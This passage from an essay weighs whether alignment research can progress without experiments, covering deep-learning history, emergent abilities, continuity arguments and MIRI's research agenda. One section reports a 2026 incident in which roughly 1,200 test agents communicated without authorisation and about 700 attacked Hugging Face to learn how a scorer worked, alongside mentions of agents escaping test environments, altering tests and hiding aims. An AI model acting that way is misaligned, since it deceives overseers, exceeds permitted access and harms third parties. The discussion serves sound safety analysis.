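Researchers did not foresee the problem of adversarial examples. Most people expected a network to give the same answer after a tiny change to an image. Bengio described a typical assumption in Scientific American, that altering a few pixels in a picture of a cat should not usually turn it into a dog.

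In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network misclassify it. They found that changes too small for a person to notice were often enough. The same images often fooled other networks, including networks trained on a separate set of examples, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

This case supports Anthropic's point that someone working from theory alone can miss large problems, but experimenters had missed this one too. The search uses the same kind of calculation as training, so researchers could have run it on the small networks of the 1980s. Ordinary tests did not reveal the weakness because they used images like the training images, and nobody had deliberately searched for the worst ones. Researchers had to think of a new question before an experiment could answer it. Defending networks against such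 images later proved difficult, and several published defences were weaker than they first appeared.

### Batch normalisation

An engineering technique can work well while its accepted explanation is wrong. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales the inputs to each layer of a network so that they have a fixed mean and variance over each batch of training examples. Networks that used it trained faster, and it became standard. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that a layer's inputs normally keep shifting during training because the earlier layers are also changing, and that batch normalisation helps by reducing this "internal covariate shift".

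Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and added random noise after each normalised layer. The noise's mean and variance changed at every training step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. If stability were the cause of the benefit, the benefit should have disappeared, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one and much better than the network without normalisation. Adding the same amount of noise to the network without normalisation stopped it from training.

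A defender could reply that the noise experiment tests the wrong kind of shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much each layer's next training step changed when the earlier layers were updated first. Batch normalisation often increased this shift. They explain its benefit differently: batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and a proof, and found that other normalisation methods worked about as well without stabilising the inputs.

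The original explanation lasted about three years, by which time the 2015 paper had over 6,000 citations. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) described it as the most widespread explanation and cited the new experiments as strong evidence against it. Engineers who used the technique got feedback every day on whether it worked, but their results would have been the same whichever explanation was true. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) pointed out that nobody had defined the original explanation precisely, which also made it hard to test. Vague terms are at least as common in conceptual alignment research, where an experimenter often has to choose a definition before designing a test.

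### Theory that predicted well

Theorists have also made successful predictions before anyone tested them. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues did so in their work on very wide networks, which have many units in each layer. Developers largely use trial and error to choose training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Trial and error is too expensive for the largest models, and settings that suit a small network usually stop working in a wider one.

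Yang and Hu worked out what happens to training as a network's width goes to infinity. Normally, a learning rate low enough to keep a very wide network stable leaves some of its layers almost unchanged. They derived how each layer's initial weights and learning rate should depend on width so that every layer learns at a similar pace. If the derivation is right, the best settings should stay about the same at any width, so developers can find them on a small model. In 2022 the team found settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and finding the settings took 7% as much compute as training it. The derivation covers only width, so the team had to test whether the settings also held for deeper networks or longer training.

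The theory of saddle points also came before the tests. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that a simple type of network has saddle points but no local minima in which training could get stuck. In 2007 the physicists Alan Bray and David Dean derived the relation between error and downward directions for random surfaces, and Dauphin and colleagues confirmed it in networks in 2014. Bengio's theoretical work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, suggested that they would struggle to retrieve information from much earlier in it. Researchers needed several advances to reduce the problem.

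These successes count against the word "only" in premise 2. Baldi and Hornik's result was correct, yet for 25 years many practitioners who could experiment on real networks believed something different. The successes all relied on a precise mathematical description of the network, whose consequences researchers could check by proof or calculation. Experiments were still necessary to show that the description fitted real networks. Bray and Dean had studied random surfaces, and nobody could have known from their mathematics alone that a network's error would behave the same way.

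### Sigmoids, ReLUs and the time available

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and thinks superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, draws a different lesson from this history. His example is the function that each unit in a network applies to its input. For decades researchers mostly used sigmoids, S-shaped curves such as 1/(1 + e^−x). This curve's slope never exceeds 1/4. Training passes a correction signal backwards through the network and multiplies it by the slope at each layer, so unless the weights compensate, ten layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so the signal can pass through without shrinking. Researchers began using this training method widely in the 1980s, but Bengio and his colleagues didn't show until 2011 that ReLUs made very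 deep networks much easier to train.

Yudkowsky's MIRI essay *AGI Ruin* uses the change from sigmoids to ReLUs as a metaphor for alignment. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, he expects researchers to be using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids when superhuman systems arrive, because simple ideas that work take decades to find.

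If he is right, moving effort to experimental work is not enough to solve the problem. Anyone with a computer could have tested a ReLU against a sigmoid in the 1980s, but the field still took about 25 years to do so. Researchers lacked the idea even though feedback was available, as with adversarial examples.

One reply is that discoveries arrive at unpredictable times, so an idea that takes decades on average may still come early. If an idea takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to arrive in any year, the chance of finding it within five years is about 15%. Yudkowsky's case is stronger if alignment needs several such ideas, because the chance of finding three independent ones within five years is only about 0.4%. These numbers also depend on how many people are looking. Few people worked on neural networks during much of the period, and a larger field would probably have found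 ReLUs sooner. Aschenbrenner put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers in 2023 at only about 300, so alignment progress may be slow at that size but could speed up if the field grew.

Engineers also made progress before they had the better idea. In 2006 researchers found that they could train deeper networks one layer at a time, which was clumsy but worked well enough. Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on the further claim that a clumsy method of aligning a superhuman system would fail in a way that leaves no chance to improve the method.

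### How much the history supports the premise

These cases are not a random sample. People remember local minima and overfitting because the results were surprising, while a theoretical prediction that came true seldom gets a famous paper. To estimate how often theory misleads, someone would have to collect predictions that theorists published before the relevant experiments and count how many failed. Nobody seems to have done this for deep learning. Four failures could come from a field where half of all predictions fail or from one where a twentieth do. The cases therefore show that experts can be confidently wrong about neural networks for years, but they don't show that experts are usually wrong.

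The cases also fit premise 2 less well than they first appear to. The premise implies that errors survive because researchers have no contact with the thing they study, but every researcher in these cases could have trained a network. In the earlier model's terms, the correction strength k stayed low because nobody ran the right test, although it was possible. This weakens the case for experiment as a sufficient remedy, but it also makes the position of research on superhuman systems look worse. If errors last for years when a decisive test takes a few days of computing, they may well last longer when nobody can run the test at all.

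Deep learning researchers were too pessimistic about local minima and overfitting, and too optimistic about how well networks would handle small changes to images. Anthropic reports that in 2019 it seemed possible that combining text with images, or reasoning logically, would be barriers to progress, and that several such barriers had fallen by 2023. This history doesn't show which way conceptual alignment research is likely to be wrong, so it is as good a reason to be less confident in predictions of safety as in predictions of catastrophe.

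Defenders of conceptual research can object that these cases are about how networks train, whereas their arguments concern incentives and goals. The claim that money and computing power help with almost any goal does not depend on the shape of an error surface. A theorist could be wrong about overfitting and still be right that a system with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them.

This objection defends only part of the argument. To conclude that a real system will seek power or turn treacherous, one also has to say which goals training will give it. A system that wants what its developers want and a system that only pretends to may behave identically on every training example. Predicting which of them training will produce is the same kind of problem that Belkin and others are working on when they ask which model training selects among many that fit the data equally well. Theorists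 cannot yet solve that problem reliably even for image classifiers. The history is therefore a good reason to distrust confident claims about which goals training will produce, including the claim by Amodei's opponents that it will inevitably produce power-seeking and any equally confident claim that it will not. It gives much less reason to doubt claims about what a system with given goals would do.

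## Whether small models tell us about large ones

Deep learning researchers could at least experiment on the kind of network they were arguing about. According to premise 3, alignment researchers cannot do this for superhuman systems, because current models cannot stand in for those systems. How far this is true depends partly on whether AI systems change in kind as they grow or only get better at what they already do.

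### From molecules to language models

The idea that systems change in kind as they grow has a well-known source in physics. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that this lets anyone work out from those laws how large collections of particles will behave.

His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid of three hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. About 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, turns inside out at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it turn inside out at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism has about 40 atoms, always twists the same way and never turns inside out. A chemist who had studied only ammonia would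 have wrongly predicted that sugar turns inside out too, although the same laws govern both.

Knowing the laws that govern a large system may not help much in explaining its behavior, even when the system is available for study. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, about 30 years before they explained it. They could examine superconductors in the laboratory all that time, whereas researchers who study superhuman systems have none to examine.

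Anderson also gives an example that is more encouraging for theorists. Physicists long pictured the atomic nucleus as a round, featureless ball. A handful of particles has no exact shape, but physicists could work out how a large football-shaped body would spin and vibrate, and they recognised an imperfect version of that pattern in the nucleus. They understood a small system by thinking about the limit of a very large one. Theorists of superhuman systems also reason about a limit, but the nuclear physicists could check their reasoning against measurements.

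Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning (ML) researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, applied Anderson's idea to ML in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022). In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he calls behaviour "emergent" when a system gains abilities that nobody designed or intended, simply because it is larger. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt (few-shot learning), which smaller models did much less well.

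### Engineers, philosophers and their guides

Steinhardt's series compares two approaches to AI safety, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach start from failures in existing systems and work on those that are already serious or that they expect to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think about the limiting case of very advanced systems, often using thought experiments such as Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

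Engineers and philosophers both worry about systems with the wrong objectives. An engineer might cite the software that chooses what people see on Facebook, while a philosopher would rely on argument and see a possible threat to humanity's existence. The two groups differ more over self-driving cars that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Philosophers tend to expect that more training data will fix such failures, and they worry more about cases where people cannot supply the right data even in principle.

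Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side but came to think that ML researchers greatly underrate Philosophy, for a reason that engineers should accept. ML has changed in kind before, so anyone who takes its record seriously should expect more such changes, and existing systems will be a poor guide to what they bring. Some important failures may be absent from every existing system and then arrive too quickly for researchers to put off studying them until they appear. He also thinks philosophers underrate data, and that neither approach is satisfactory.

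He calls the things people reason from "anchors". Most discussions of AI failures rely on present models or on humans, and he adds thought experiments as a third anchor. In *Anchor weights for ML*, he weights each anchor by how much he relies on it. Present models get 4, thought experiments get 2, and humans get 0.3, partly because humanity is a single example. He gives 3 to complex systems in general, an anchor he thinks most people overlook. With the minor anchors included, present models have about 37% of the total weight and thought experiments about 19%.

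Steinhardt thinks it is indefensible to give present models five times as much weight as thought experiments, or the reverse. That would rule out the strongest form of the feedback-loop argument, which gives almost no weight to anything except experiment. However, the weights are only his judgement. One reader objected that they mean little without a specific question, since future systems will probably resemble humans only in some respects, but Steinhardt had already said that the weight he would use depends on the question. Present models may be an excellent guide to whether small changes to an image will still confuse a network, but a poor guide to what a system would do if nobody could stop it.

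### Which findings carry over

Steinhardt's main disagreement with the Philosophy approach is that he thinks experimental results generalise surprisingly far, even across changes in kind. His first case is adversarial examples, which researchers found in 2013. Neural networks had changed a great deal by 2022, but as far as he knew, all of them were still vulnerable, and training on such examples was the main partial remedy for all of them.

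His second case is data efficiency. From about 2016, researchers found that a network already trained on a lot of data needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more and better initial data reduced the number further. Extending that trend leads to few-shot learning. People who measured how many examples models needed can therefore see few-shot learning as the continuation of a trend, even if it surprised those who watched only what models could do.

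Steinhardt also draws on molecular biology. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of biologists studied viruses that infect bacteria because these were the simplest organisms they could find. Some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them much about complex life. The group's work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which became the basis of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod's later work on gene regulation in bacteria also applied to more complex organisms, although a bacterium has one cell and a human has about 30 trillion.

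Biologists had better grounds for extrapolating from bacteria to humans than ML researchers have for extrapolating from small models to large ones, because all known life has a common ancestry. Steinhardt accepts some of this objection, but replies that the reason a finding generalises is often obvious only afterwards. A reader of his essay raised a harder objection, that the biologists already knew a lot about humans and could look in bacteria for mechanisms that humans share. Aliens who had studied only bacteria and never seen a human might conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two.

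Steinhardt's ML examples are features that researchers found in smaller models and again in larger ones. Finding no sign of power-seeking in a present model is a different kind of result, because applying it to larger models means assuming that what is absent now will stay absent. The "more is different" view gives a reason to distrust that assumption in particular. Present models are therefore better evidence that an existing weakness will persist than that no new one will arise.

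Steinhardt also agrees that nobody could rely on experiments if an AI much more capable than people deliberately distorted researchers' measurements. He thinks people would already have lost by then, so the task is to keep training from ever producing such a system. Experiments on weaker models can help only if the warning signs appear early enough to do that.

### Two conclusions from the same premise

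Anthropic argues that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones that exist. Large models differ in kind from small ones, and some of the differences appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow, so experiments on small models are not enough. Some safety methods also work only on large models. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and researchers learn little from models that argue badly. Anthropic adds that if large models are very dangerous, compelling evidence of the danger will probably have to come from them.

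Frontier models are small compared with a superhuman system. If small models are a poor guide to frontier models, frontier models may be an equally poor guide to superhuman systems. Anthropic plans to study how safety methods change as models grow, which helps if the changes follow a trend. But someone who expects an abrupt change beyond the largest model tested could accept all of Anthropic's results and still be just as worried.

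Yudkowsky expects many of the hardest alignment problems not to appear at safer levels of capability. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that alignment must work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone operates a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He agrees that researchers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but those lessons must carry over from conditions in which a failure does little damage to ones in which it kills everyone. He thinks people would probably solve alignment, as they have solved other engineering problems, if they had unlimited retries.

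John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a related argument in a 2022 essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In iterative design, engineers build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Wentworth reasons that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive without special effort from alignment researchers, so they should concentrate on the situations where it fails.

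Iteration can fail when capability increases so fast that nobody has time to respond, or when a system hides its aims from the people testing it. Wentworth also thinks it can fail without speed or deception. A model trained for human approval loses the faults that people notice and keeps the rest, so each round of correction makes the remaining faults harder to see. Iteration can also fail when nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines a person who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works, but the person never asks whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, and learns the answer only after the plans have spread.

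This list alone is not enough to support Wentworth's conclusion about where to put effort. Where iteration fails, the problem may be so hard that more research would barely change the outcome. Effort does the most good where success is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, which is why Anthropic aims its research at scenarios of intermediate difficulty. Iteration can also fail because a developer in a hurry skips it, and more testing would help with that.

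### The reply from continuity

The usual reply is that capability will grow in steps small enough for researchers to learn from each one. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025) call this "approximate continuity" and make it one of the main assumptions of Google DeepMind's approach. They assume that general capabilities will not make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. They admit that if developers went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, the developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

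Shah and colleagues conclude that researchers can test their methods repeatedly as capabilities improve, and so detect assumptions that fail only at higher capability levels. They also conclude that researchers don't need methods that would work on an arbitrarily capable system, since researchers can prepare for the next few increases in scale and postpone work on anything beyond them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a superhuman system is ten steps beyond present models and that a safety method has a 90% chance of still working after each step. If nobody tests the method along the way, the chance that it fails somewhere is about 65%. If developers test it after every step and repair whatever has broken, the risk of a fatal failure falls to 10% when only the tenth step could be fatal, and to about 27% when any of the last three could be. Continuity makes the critical try closer to systems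 already tested, but some step must still be the first at which failure is fatal.

Yudkowsky would also argue that the treacherous turn makes this step different from the others. A deceptive system's chance of seizing power may rise smoothly from one model to the next, but its behaviour would change suddenly once that chance was high enough. A defender of continuity can answer that systems will sometimes misjudge their chances, so a few would probably try too early and fail, which would warn people.

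According to one reader's summary, Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that capability improvements have usually worked well with the alignment methods already in use, which suggests that they will continue to. This is a reasonable extrapolation for the next few models, but the record is weaker evidence about the first critical try, because every success so far comes from a model too weak for failure to be fatal.

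The assumption is about the size of the steps between models, not the time between them. Shah and colleagues think AI systems might speed up AI research so much that people would have very little time to notice problems between steps, and that AI may have to take over some of the safety work. Their approach covers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave new risks from superintelligence for future research, so they do not claim to solve the problem Yudkowsky describes.

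### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The continuity assumption would be doubtful if abilities often appeared without warning. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many cases in which abilities seemed to do so. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then scores rose sharply.

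One of their cases shows that a smaller model's failure can mislead researchers about larger models. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

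Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, the model's chance of getting each one right doesn't depend on the others, and it gets credit only if all ten are right.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
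| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a long answer counts as correct only when every symbol is right, a model that improves steadily from 50% to 80% on each symbol still seems almost unable to do the task, then appears to master it between 80% and 99%. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers to give partial credit and found smooth improvement. With more test questions, they also found that the small models had some ability even on the strict score. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable score.

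Later work complicated both positions. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when the score gives partial credit. That same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models directly on a task to predict when larger models would manage it without such training. In some cases, the predictions worked for models that used up to four times as much computing power. That is useful for planning the next model, but it falls far short of a forecast about superhuman systems.

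Rosie Zhao and colleagues suggested in 2025 that chance in training explains some of the jumps. On certain tasks, models of the same size either learn the skill or don't, depending on their random starting point, and the share that learn it rises smoothly with size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size sees a sudden jump. That same year, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues pooled earlier results and found that a simple trend closely fitted performance on particular tasks in only 39% of cases. The dispute appears unresolved in 2026. Researchers can predict average performance fairly well, but they often can't predict when a model will acquire a particular skill.

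Schaeffer's result helps researchers only if they know what to measure. They can track partial progress towards an ability they already worry about and may see it coming, but they won't track progress towards one that nobody has thought of. The strict score can also be the one that matters. An attack that needs ten successful steps may do little damage until a system can complete them all, so smooth progress on each step could produce an abrupt change in the danger.

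### A test of many agents

A July 2026 incident involved a change in the number of AI agents as well as in their abilities. OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks. It intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and tests, but many of them did not in this one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking the company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

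Incidents with individual agents gave some reason to expect cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. But the typical published case from early 2026 involved one agent that altered a test or read an answer file. Even after news of the attack came out, one investigator began by assuming that a few agents had escaped separately, or that a single agent had created several helpers. She also assumed they were trying to steal the answers.

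Theorists had predicted something closer to what happened, but only in general terms. In a note on the LessWrong forum's page for the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a curator writes that people long ago predicted the general pattern of capable systems deceiving and cooperating to pursue an unimportant goal. The curator admits to having had no accurate predictions about the details or the 2026 timing. Many possible incidents would fit such a broad prediction, so this one supports it only modestly.

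*AGI Ruin* predicts more specifically that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent even if people tried to set them against one another. Yudkowsky had in mind systems capable enough to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He was right that separate agents might combine, but the agents that did so in 2026 were far less capable and coordinated simply by exchanging messages.

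METR also reports that some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others, which fits poorly with the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. Nobody yet knows why they did this. The causes of the behaviour were outside the investigators' remit. The investigators also had six days at OpenAI, could not query the model most involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Many of the agents they studied had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so the same models might behave differently under ordinary conditions.

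Anderson was writing about what happens when many similar things interact, so in one respect this case is closer to his physics than the dispute over emergent abilities is. Testing a single agent cannot show how a thousand will cooperate, and it will usually miss rare behaviour too. If one agent in 10,000 would start such a network, a test of 100 separate agents has about a 1% chance of including one that would, while a batch of 20,000 has about an 86% chance. Once one agent starts the network, others that would never have started one can join it. Researchers could have studied this with existing models by running large groups of agents together under close supervision, but they would first have had to suspect that isolated agents might find one another.

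## Alignment agendas worked out on paper: criticism and defence

According to premise 4, research without feedback accumulates errors, and nobody can tell its progress from drift. Some alignment programmes that began on paper have now run for years, so their records offer a rough check on this premise. A programme may disappoint because it lacked feedback, but it may also disappoint because its researchers guessed wrongly how developers would build AI, or because the problem was too hard for anyone to solve in the time.

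### What MIRI set out to define

MIRI called its main programme highly reliable agent design. Its stated aim, in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, was to learn how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, describes four of its topics:

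- Induction: how a system should learn about a world that contains the system itself, and perhaps other agents that are simulating it.
- Decision theory: how it should choose when copies of it exist, or when others can predict its choice.
- Logical uncertainty: how confident it should be in a mathematical claim that follows from what it knows but would take too long to prove.
- Vingean reflection: how it can trust a more capable successor without being able to simulate it.

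Ideally, the answers would together fully describe an AI system that pursues a goal in the world, though the description could ignore how long the system's calculations take. The nearest existing description was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. No computer could run AIXI, and its definition places the agent outside the world it acts on, so the agent cannot represent the possibility that something will damage its own hardware.

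Some of this work was about agents that prove theorems, and one reviewer doubted that real AI systems would reason that way. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He explained that MIRI used logic because it was the simplest setting in which to study a reasoner that lacks time to work out everything its beliefs imply. To choose problems, MIRI's researchers imagined designing an aligned system with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for obstacles they still could not overcome. They seldom worked backwards from an imagined disaster.

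### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is the programme's best-known result on logical uncertainty. In ordinary probability theory, a perfectly consistent reasoner is certain of everything that follows from its beliefs. The definition of π determines all its digits, so such a reasoner would be certain of every digit, including those nobody has calculated. A real reasoner that has not calculated a digit should give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10%.

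MIRI already had two partial methods. One respected logical relations, so that two claims known to be incompatible never got probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other respected patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π it would give a distant digit the same probability of being 5 as of being 3. Soares reports that the simple versions of the two methods conflicted, and that attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

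Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the system posts prices, while a separate program slowly proves theorems. Any reasonably fast program can act as a trader and buy or sell at those prices. A trader exploits the system if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a system that no trader can exploit.

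Suppose the system keeps pricing claims of the form "this digit of π is 7" at 15 cents. A trader that sells one share per digit collects 15 cents and pays out $1 about a tenth of the time, so it gains 5 cents per digit on average. If the price never changed, a trader that kept its bets small relative to its funds could win without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better than chance.

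Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors exist. Their algorithm limits each trader's losses, merges all the traders into one, and finds prices each day at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. The algorithm is far too slow to be useful, and the proof shows what the prices do eventually but not how soon. When a reviewer complained that one of the earlier methods was slow, Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing definitions of ideal induction could not run on any computer, so he counted an extremely slow algorithm as progress.

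### Twelve reviewers and five results

In 2016 Open Philanthropy evaluated this work unusually thoroughly. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four of the funder's technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Each of the first four papers went to two of these advisers, and the funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, after a presentation by MIRI. Dewey spent about 100 hours on the overall research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

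Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper on self-reference in a theorem-proving program, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy said its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

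The funder gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, and called its low estimate of the agenda's potential particularly tentative. Its reasons for giving anything included MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and the possibility that the funder had misjudged the research.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they lacked time for enough discussion. If that was right, the review could not show whether MIRI had made such progress. But research that outsiders cannot assess without long conversations also gets little correction from them. Another weakness was the choice of papers, which favoured newer staff at the funder's request. Logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work, got the least outside scrutiny.

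A year later, a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017). The funder remained sceptical of the research, but now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

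These events support the second half of premise 4. A well-funded and conscientious effort could not establish whether the programme was making progress that mattered, and one more reader could change the funder's decision. The events offer little support for the claim that errors accumulate, because the reviewers mostly disputed the importance of MIRI's theorems rather than their correctness.

### Dewey's doubts

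In a summary that Kaufman reproduced, Dewey based the case for MIRI's programme on the danger of building a powerful system without understanding how it should reason. He found it helpful to think of the programme as basic science, like the work of Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing, who worked on problems that puzzled them and uncovered truths that would have been hard to predict. He also agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfactory.

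Dewey mainly doubted that the theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. He expected that if MIRI's approach were going to apply to advanced systems, some early results would apply to current ones, especially if the two kinds of system were similar. Theorists can test this without a superhuman system. Dewey thought a success would raise his confidence more than anything else was likely to.

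He also noted that few AI researchers supported the programme. He took this as evidence against it, but he knew that unpopularity can mislead. Few professional philosophers supported MIRI's work on decision theory either, though he thought it was a significant advance in philosophy.

Dewey estimated that, if researchers did little other alignment work, a mature version of the theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems. He lowered this to about 10% because he found another approach, training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of, more promising. He still wanted MIRI to continue at roughly its existing size so that others could find out if he was wrong. One commenter suggested that the other approach might look better only because it was newer and had faced less criticism.

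In a reply under Dewey's essay, Soares said that MIRI did not think every small bug would cause a catastrophe. It worried about early design choices that look minor but make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares expected a project with a seriously flawed design to fail most often in harmless ways, for example because the system did not work or was obviously misaligned. He did not expect its developers to be able to improvise a solution late on.

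### Shannon's chess program

MIRI's defenders often compare its work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must be hiding a person, because no machine could choose moves in a game whose course can't be fixed in advance. There was a person inside, but Poe was wrong about what machines could do. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every possible continuation to the end of the game, then work backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them.

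Shannon estimated that there were about 10^120 possible games of chess, too many for any machine to list. He therefore proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the positions reached, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on. IBM's Deep Blue used a much-refined version of this search when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

MIRI concludes that people who cannot describe a solution even with unlimited computing power are confused about the problem, and that faster computers will not fix this. It later called its aim "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Poe was confused about chess in this sense, and Shannon cleared up the confusion 47 years before a machine could beat the champion.

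Shannon had two advantages that MIRI lacked. First, the rules of chess define winning exactly, so anyone could check his reasoning or test it on a simpler game such as noughts and crosses. Nobody has a comparable definition of an aligned system. Second, the designers of Deep Blue built the kind of program he had described. If the first champion-level program had been a network that learned to pick moves without any search, Shannon's analysis would have been just as correct but much less useful. MIRI's theory is closer to that situation, because developers train today's language models without first working out how they should reason.

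### How MIRI changed course

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning, alongside the first. In 2017 it began more projects, which it mostly kept private, that involved more programming and looked for ways to build AI that people could understand better. At the end of 2020 it said these projects had largely failed, meaning that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in them to make them MIRI's main focus. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and the team working on the older theory left.

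In *The Problem*, a later statement of its views, MIRI concludes from two decades of studying the technical side that nobody is anywhere near being able to give a superhuman system a lasting concern for worthwhile goals. It wants governments to halt development. In 2026 MIRI was mainly trying to gain time for others to solve the problem, though it still had a very small alignment team.

MIRI has not said that its early theory was false, and Soares's account of why he and the funder's advisers disagreed in 2016 better explains the change. He thought that aligning a superhuman system without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be harder than they thought. He also thought that basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI came first more easily than they thought. Events so far count against the second belief, since developers have kept training larger networks and no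 better-understood alternative has caught up. The first is untested, since nobody has tried to align a superhuman system.

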